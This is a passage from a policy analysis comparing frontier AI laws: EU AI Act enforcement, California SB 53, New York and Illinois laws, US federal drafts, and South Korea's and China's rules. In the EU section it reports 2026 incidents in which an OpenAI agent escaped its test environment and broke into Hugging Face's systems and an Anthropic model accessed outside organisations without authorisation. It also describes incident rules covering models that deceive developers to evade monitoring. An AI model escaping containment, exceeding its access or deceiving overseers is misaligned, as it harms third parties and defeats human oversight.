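2. It evaluates the model (Article 92) if the answers are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts.
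3. It requests measures (Article 93). The maker may have to comply with a neglected duty, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It imposes a fine (Article 101) of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

The Commission can fine a maker without completing the first three steps. A maker that intentionally or negligently gives a misleading answer at the first step can be liable straight away. Before any fine, the Commission must send the maker its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

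The rules for AI systems allow inspections of company premises and daily penalties, but the chapter on models does not. The AI Office could therefore search a company's European offices when investigating its chatbot, but would have to rely on requests and technical access to investigate the underlying model. This is odd because the safety duties concern the model.

A recall is the most severe measure, but how well it works depends on how the maker released the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for European customers within hours, but nobody can reliably recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. Withdrawal also hurts builders, who may have done nothing wrong. The builder of the hiring tool, for example, would have to move to another model at short notice and repeat its tests. The Commission therefore has good reason to try less drastic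 measures first.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were not that simple. Mätzler's firm, which represents model makers in the EU, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the AI Office now expected makers to have checked whether their models were covered, written the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Makers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

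Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 providers received requests. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a summary of their training content.

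If the figure of 30 is right, the AI Office looked beyond the developers of the most capable models, since Epoch AI had counted only 12 developers above the systemic-risk threshold by mid-2025. The AI Office chose companies that had avoided voluntary contact, which also rewarded those that had cooperated. This approach is a sensible use of a small staff, provided the AI Office also checks whether the cooperative companies' answers are true.

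The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. If the hiring tool's builder cannot get the information that Article 53 requires, it can now report the company whose model it depends on without having to sue.

### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Security incidents in the summer of 2026 were the first hard test of enforcement. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 31 July, senior Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

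On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent both companies requests about the incidents. The office had first judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since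 changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One difficulty is that the Act may not cover models a company keeps for itself, such as the one behind much of the Hugging Face break-in. A decision against either company could therefore end up before the Court of Justice, which would settle how far the duties apply to models used only inside a company.

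By 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no decisions or fines under the model rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations as early as December.

### What the incidents do to the case for relief

The incidents came too late to influence the Omnibus, which the Parliament and the Council had both approved by the end of June, but they are relevant to the older argument that the risk lies in the application. When the models entered other organisations' systems, nobody had built them into a product for customers. Only the developers could have contained the tests better or noticed sooner what was happening, so a law that placed duties only on application builders and users would have missed the companies best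 able to prevent the harm.

The safety duties had applied for almost a year and did not prevent the incidents, as advocates of relief can point out in reply. But the Commission could not yet penalise anyone during that year, so the period is better evidence about duties without sanctions than about enforced ones. That arrangement was closer to what France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023 than to the current law.

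A more important concern is that companies may test less boldly if every accident in a test leads to a fine. The models escaped during tests, and the Act requires makers of the most capable models to test them. The Commission could avoid discouraging tests by penalising careless containment and treating an accident in a well-secured test more leniently.

The incidents are also evidence about only two companies, both at the frontier. They support duties on security, monitoring and incident reporting for the most capable models. They do not show that small makers need the same duties, and they have no bearing on copyright policies or training summaries. If anything, they strengthen the case for two tiers of duties.

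Many governments seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The call isn't binding, but it makes a new exemption for the largest developers harder to defend.

### The November letter and the business side

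In November 2026, three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter asking the EU's heads of state and government to ensure full enforcement of the rules for frontier AI. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, the signatories argue that systemic risk changed fundamentally in 2026, as the latest models became dangerously capable of cyberattacks and some attacked European IT systems.

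They want the Commission to follow up its requests with every step the law allows, up to fines and removal from the market. This goes too far if it means escalating regardless of how the companies answer, but it is reasonable to demand that the Commission do more than collect replies.

The signatories' second demand is that the EU be able to check what companies report about themselves, such as how much compute they used and what their evaluations found. This addresses a weakness of the Act, because its most demanding duties depend on those reports. The compute figure matters most, because a company's own figure largely decides whether it has safety duties at all. Article 92 already permits evaluations, so the EU mainly needs staff and equipment rather than a new law.

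Such checks would add little work for honest companies, which have to keep these records anyway. The signatories also claim their proposals would benefit European companies. That is plausible for builders, who could trust a maker's documentation more, but less certain for Mistral, which would face the same checks as its American competitors.

No company or trade association appears to have answered the letter directly. The closest statement of the opposing view is The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), which 59 entrepreneurs, scientists and other leaders published on 15 October, a month before the letter. Its first priority is "Simplification over Suffocation". Euronews' *Europe's AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing* (2026) covered the appeal in November, when the debate about enforcement was most intense.

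The letter says Europe has a fraction of its rivals' capital and computing power, and urges leaders to act while they negotiate the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Its other four priorities concern the growth of European companies, investment, research institutions and strategy. Lighter duties for model makers would do little to advance any of these. Simplification could still help companies that spend scarce staff time on overlapping rules. It is also compatible with the checks the November signatories want, which would mostly affect the few companies that train the largest models.

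## United States, 2023 to 2026: Duties for the largest developers only

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models, but these bind only companies that train the very largest general-purpose models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

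In the EU, even the maker of an ordinary general-purpose model must document it and inform the companies that build on it. The American frontier laws have no such lower tier of duties. If the builder of the hiring tool buys its language model from a smaller maker, these laws give the builder no right to information about the model. General law still applies to the smaller maker, including the duty to take reasonable care, so a person harmed by its model may be able to sue.

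### The 2023 order and the veto of SB 1047

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP, low enough to include the largest version of the protein model ESM3. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

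California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe two main parts. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans explaining how they would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would also have required them to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sued for damages if a breach of this duty caused one. Critics feared that cheaper computing would soon bring ordinary models over the threshold, so an amendment limited the bill to models that cost at least $100 million in compute to train.

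Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a model's users worked in a high-risk setting. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, attributes the veto to the bill's excessive breadth and insufficient attention to risk.

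Size is a rough measure of risk, but this is a weak reason to reject duties for large models. If small models can be equally dangerous, the remedy is to add some duties for their makers. A year later Newsom signed a law that again applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP but imposed different duties. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that state bills moved from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a state working group of experts, set out principles for such laws without supporting any particular bill.

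### Whom SB 53 covers

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* calls it the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), confirms two tests:

- A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
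- A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates.

California's compute threshold for a frontier model is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

The developer must itself use, or intend to use, the required amount of compute. A builder that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with 10²³ FLOP has used a thousandth of that amount, so on a natural reading it has no duties. Keeping a model in-house exempts a developer only from publishing a transparency report, because the Act's other duties don't depend on release.

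| | Maker below 10²⁶ | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | None | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| **Report with each new model** | None | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| **Risks from internal use** | None | None | Regular summaries to the state |
| **Critical safety incidents** | None | Report | Report |
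| **Misleading statements** | None | Banned on catastrophic risk | Also banned on compliance with its framework |
| **Whistleblowers** | None | No retaliation | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| **Civil penalty under the Act** | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The middle column shows a second form of relief. Smaller frontier developers have several duties, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. A laboratory with billions from investors but few customers could therefore fail to report an incident without risking a civil penalty under the Act.

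### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

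This definition does not cover a model that unfairly marks down job applicants, however many people it harms. Under SB 53, a company that builds a hiring tool on the model also has no right to more information than the developer publishes for everyone.

The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it reviews those measures before release or extensive internal use. It must also cover outside assessors, security for unreleased models, incident response and internal governance. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

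Under the Act, each company writes its own rules in a published framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk. This lets developers adapt as the technology changes, but a company that makes few or vague commitments takes on less legal risk than a careful one that makes precise commitments. Publication partly corrects this, because outsiders can compare frameworks and see when a company weakens its own.

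Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must state the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in the model card it would publish anyway, which limits the extra paperwork.

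Companies may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. But SB 53 does not require them to send that version to the state. If it did, an official could check whether the published text gave a fair picture, which METR found to be a problem with Anthropic's risk report.

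### Incidents, including those inside the company

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals the model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury;
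- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This list is narrow. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without any reported deaths or injuries. OpenAI probably had to report the break-in under SB 53 only if the damage reached the catastrophic level or the models had deceived the company in the way the fourth item describes. A law meant to give the state early warning should also cover serious near misses.

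SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally more clearly than the EU's rules do. Large developers must send the Office a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. From 2027 the Office must publish an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

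SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent these employees from making such reports. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

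The whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and inform directors and officers about reports at least once a quarter.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is small:

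California: $1 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.01% of revenue

EU: 3% × $10 billion = $300 million

A large developer could treat a $1 million penalty as a minor cost of releasing a model on time, although penalties for several violations can add up, and a public lawsuit may do the developer more harm than the penalty would.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill. An earlier version required companies to hire auditors from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final Act does not. Other changes made the law stricter. The final Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from more than 100 in the earlier version.

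### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, SB 315, follow California's model. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, identifies three main differences from SB 53. Both states:

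- require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days;
- allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations;
- require large frontier developers to keep the state informed about their ownership and business.

Illinois also requires an annual independent audit of large developers' safety practices. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, describes the audits as the law's central requirement.

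A developer subject to all three laws has to meet the strictest rule on each point. It will probably run a single reporting process with a 72-hour deadline, and its Illinois audit will examine many of the practices described in its California framework. Illinois has therefore raised the standard for the largest developers outside the state as well. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) presents the law as part of a push for a national framework led by the states.

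### How much a state can verify

*Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose how those practices work, and public bodies check the disclosures.

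In the report, Singer and colleagues treat SB 53 as a first step. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They think choices made in the first years, such as how detailed a framework must be, will determine how the law works later. Several of them have since joined organisations affected by the law, including Anthropic and California's Office of Emergency Services. Readers therefore have reason to look closely at the recommendations, though most would increase scrutiny of developers.

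John Bailey reaches a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier*, published by the American Enterprise Institute in October 2026. Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This agreement is significant because the institute generally favours free markets, and such think tanks are often sceptical of new technology rules.

So far, SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on checking what they say. It requires no audits and gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to test a model or demand access to it. California depends on companies' documents, incident reports and employees willing to speak up. The Illinois audits fill part of this gap, if the auditors are competent and independent of the companies that hire them.

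### Regulating companies instead of models

SB 53 combines a test for the model with a test for the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that coverage should depend mainly on the company test. Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after writing the paper and now works at OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

They also object to model tests for reasons other than the weakness of compute as a measure of danger. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count compute from training runs that fail and restart, or from learning after release. If states decided differently, a model might count as frontier in one state but not in another. A test based on dangerous capabilities would avoid these questions but give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities. The Council's 2022 disclaimer rule for the AI Act had a similar flaw.

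A law that regulates models one by one could also miss dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an important training method from a foreign spy, or quietly abolish its safety committee. It might own a highly capable model that contains little information about pathogens and a weaker one that contains a great deal, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

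Ball and Ramakrishnan are also unenthusiastic about regulating uses. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects access to jobs or services. Under a literal reading of the bill, a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

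This is a good objection to a badly drafted bill, but a narrower law could cover software that ranks job applicants without covering every job advertisement. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models. A rejected applicant needs a rule for the industries that use AI, because neither SB 53 nor a company-based version of it deals with unfair scores.

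Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, a company has duties if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, which American law largely regulates as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A regulator could require regular reports on all of a developer's work without having to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

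The spending test fully covers a laboratory that spends $2 billion of its investors' money on research and earns $50 million from customers. Under SB 53, which uses revenue, the same laboratory has only the lighter duties, and only if it trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Spending is the better measure here because a company can build a dangerous model before it has much to sell.

A company could try to evade the duties by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. SB 53 guards against similar evasion by counting affiliates' revenue.

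Small developers with capable models are harder to cover. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's compute threshold. A company test covers o1-mini because OpenAI made it, but would miss an equally capable model from a start-up. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the largest companies may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They argue that the most advanced developers would still need special supervision, and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

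Their reply justifies regulating the largest companies first, but not leaving everyone else out permanently. SB 53's findings state that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that California may then need another law. The AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model below the Act's compute threshold. A similar power, limited to models with evidence of serious danger, would let California respond without burdening every start-up.

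The legal definitions will also need updating. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition puts unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can make them.

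### Drafts in Congress that would override the states

Companies face penalties under the state laws, but not yet under any of the federal measures.

| Measure | Status | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois law** | Enacted | Yes, for those they cover |
| **Executive order of June 2026** | Signed | No, participation is voluntary |
| **Great American AI Act** | House discussion draft, June 2026 | No |
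| **Senate frontier AI bill** | Draft under negotiation, September 2026 | No |
| **White House Accord** | Six companies signed | No |

Much of the federal debate concerns pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. The White House has since proposed pre-emption again in its National Policy Framework, which would create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Pre-emption without equivalent federal duties would be the broadest relief American developers could get.

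Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the House draft, a compromise, on 4 June 2026 to collect comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). LawAI (2026) reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to accept pre-emption. The cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan.

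The draft would suspend state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. In return, it would write much of SB 53 into federal law. FPF describes several differences:

- A company with revenue of $50 million or less would have no frontier duties, even if it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Developers would have to report some incidents even if nobody had been hurt, but the definition leaves out deception by a model.
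- Large developers would have to hire a licensed outside body within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, to check their compliance and their handling of catastrophic risks. It would see unredacted documents.
- Each day of a violation would count separately, with a maximum fine of $1 million.

FPF suggests that these fines may be less strict than the states', because state authorities might punish several violations on the same day. For a single long violation, the federal draft could be much stricter. If a company failed to publish its framework for 30 days, the maximum would be:

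30 × $1 million = $30 million

SB 53 has no daily rule, so the same failure might cost $1 million there.

The draft would only partly lighten the load on the largest developers. They would follow one set of rules instead of three, but they would face more frequent audits than in Illinois, by an auditor with access to evidence that the public can't see. Their load would be much lighter if Congress kept the pre-emption and dropped the audits.

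State laws on how companies use AI would remain, so a state could still regulate hiring tools. But FPF warns that if such a law required changes to how a developer trains or tests its model, it would be hard to tell whether the law would remain in force.

Senate negotiators were considering stronger powers in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

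A power to block a release goes beyond SB 53, which lets a company release a risky model if it discloses the required information and follows its own framework. By mid-September, the negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Until they publish a text, nobody can tell whether the duty would be stricter than the reasonable care that general law already requires.

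Congress had enacted neither draft by 6 December 2026. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the Congress that takes office in January to want stricter AI rules but notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Londono hopes the result will be a light law. The result could also be no law, which would leave the state rules in place.

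### Voluntary promises to the White House

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for national security risks before release. The review can last up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90, but Trump delayed signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The framework behind the reviews is confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump in September to publish it. Secrecy is harder to defend for the rules that decide which models the government examines than for the details of a weapons test.

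On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord, which contained four commitments but no dates. Trump then set up an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its tasks include preventing "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

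The task force and the six companies agreed on dates on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

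The White House says the controls are meant to stop models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways" (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). They therefore address the kind of break-in that happened in the summer. The dates also give outsiders something definite to check within weeks, much sooner than Congress could pass a law.

But a company can hire an auditor by December 31 and still avoid serious scrutiny. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The announced commitments also set no penalty for missing a date, and developers that did not sign have made no promise. The Illinois audits are a firmer safeguard because a company can't withdraw from them.

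SB 53 could make some of these promises enforceable. If a large developer writes its new controls or audits into its California safety framework, it must follow them or risk a penalty. It also must not mislead the public about whether it is complying. Companies can avoid this enforcement by leaving their White House commitments out of the framework, and Congress could end it by pre-empting SB 53.

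## South Korea, China, Japan, Britain and Brazil, and a comparison across the laws

South Korea's AI law uses the same compute threshold as California's SB 53, 10²⁶ FLOP. China regulates generative AI services offered to the public, regardless of the model's size. Brazil's pending bill has two tiers of duties, like the EU's AI Act. Japan and Britain have so far imposed almost no special rules on model developers.

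### South Korea: a threshold and two further conditions

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, after a subcommittee merged about 20 rival bills, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. The Act and its enforcement decree, which fills in the details, took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces both.

The Act is as much an industrial policy as a safety law. Its first article includes both human rights and national competitiveness in its statement of purpose (CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). The official index by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 17 articles on developing AI and its industry, and six on what companies must do.

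Those six articles cover generative AI, "high-impact" AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, and "high-performance" AI. Only the rules for high-performance AI are aimed at model makers as such. According to Eichen, in *A window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, they apply if a model meets all of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP (some English versions add "per second", but the threshold counts total operations);
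- it represents the state of the art;
- it could have a widespread and significant impact on life, safety or fundamental rights.

The Ministry of Science and ICT said it chose the 10²⁶ threshold in view of rules abroad and advances in the technology. Its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the EU's lower threshold and California's, and describes an approach focused on promotion rather than regulation. The minister hoped the decree would help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

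Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that in January 2026 the government believed no model in the world met the conditions. Compute alone can't explain this, because Epoch AI estimated the training compute of xAI's Grok-3 at well above 10²⁶ FLOP. Officials may have thought that Grok-3 was no longer state of the art, or had no figure from xAI. The government's assessment is now almost a year old, and it will be hard to maintain if as many models have since passed the threshold as Epoch AI projected.

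ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) calls compute thresholds a blunt tool and recommends that South Korea drop its own. The extra conditions partly address this objection, since they can exempt a large but harmless model from the duties. But the state-of-the-art condition also exempts a dangerous model as soon as better ones overtake it.

### What South Korea asks of a covered developer

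The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks for as long as the model is in use, and run a system for responding to incidents. It must send the ministry documentation of both within three months of determining that the law covers its model. According to Eichen, the decree and the ministry's guidelines also expect the developer to update its list of risks every quarter and to keep the people who assess those risks independent of the development, business and marketing teams. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar rule for chief risk officers.

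After a safety incident, the developer has 24 hours to tell the ministry, seven days to report its first response and 15 days to report how it resolved the incident. Incidents include loss of control and exposure of sensitive data if the impact is significant, so the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would fit this definition more easily than California's. However, the guidelines aren't binding, so a company that missed a deadline set only in them could argue that it had broken no law.

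South Korea's rules can also apply to a company that builds on a covered model. It may become responsible for the safety duties if it retrains at least a third of the parameters (Eichen's text has "retaining", evidently a slip), changes the model's risks by fine-tuning, or integrates the model with high-impact AI. The EU's limit is also one third, but of the original training compute. A small hiring-tool builder that fine-tunes every parameter of a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²³ FLOP uses a thousandth of the original compute, far below the EU's limit. South Korea has spared most model makers, but it could still treat this builder as the developer of a frontier model.

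The hiring tool itself may fall outside the high-impact rules. The Act lists employment decisions, but under the guidelines a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. A recruiter who reads every CV would probably meet that standard, but one who reads only the ten highest-scoring CVs probably would not. This exception is generous to builders, because a busy recruiter is least likely to check the applicants a tool ranks lowest.

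A builder that puts a general-purpose model into a high-impact tool counts as both a developer and an operator. It must manage risks, plan how to explain results, protect users, ensure human supervision and keep records.

### The grace period and the campaign to extend it

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300. The Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for it: ignoring a corrective order, failing to tell users about AI, and failing to appoint a domestic representative. A frontier developer with no risk management would therefore receive an order first, and would be fined only if it ignored that order.

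The ministry is also holding off on investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Companies must still comply with the duties, which the ministry had refused to suspend, according to Yoo's (2025) *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

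The one-year grace period on sanctions under South Korea's AI Basic Act ends in January 2027. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend it. The federation complained that the transparency standards are unclear and that the ministry has not finished its notice on high-impact AI (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). In a survey presented in January, only 2 per cent of 101 start-ups had a plan and were preparing for the law.

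This is a fair argument for delaying fines on builders, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties for a similar reason, because standards were missing. The argument is weak for frontier developers, since their threshold is final and hardly any start-up can afford to train a model above it. The ministry could extend the grace period for high-impact AI and let it end for high-performance AI.

As of 9 December, the ministry had not decided. A study group it had run for about eight months favours minimal regulation, because AI has caused no particular problems so far and global competition is fierce, according to 박 (2026), in *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥…에이전트는 현재 법제로*. The lack of known problems is weak evidence, because the ministry mostly did not investigate during the year. In November a national AI strategy committee decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones, as 김 (2026) reports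 in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

Some legislators want stricter rules. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Depending on its final wording, this power could cover a dangerous model below 10²⁶ FLOP, as the European Commission's designation power does in the EU. Another bill would divide the labelling of AI-generated content between the developer, which would add machine-readable marks, and the company that runs the service, which would add visible ones.

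### China: duties that begin with the public

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other authorities issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public is exempt.

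The provider of a public service must:

- use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis for using personal data;
- take steps against discrimination when it chooses data and when it designs and trains the model;
- keep the output within the state's content rules, which demand respect for "core socialist values" and forbid incitement to subvert state power;
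- stop illegal output when it finds any, correct the model and report the matter.

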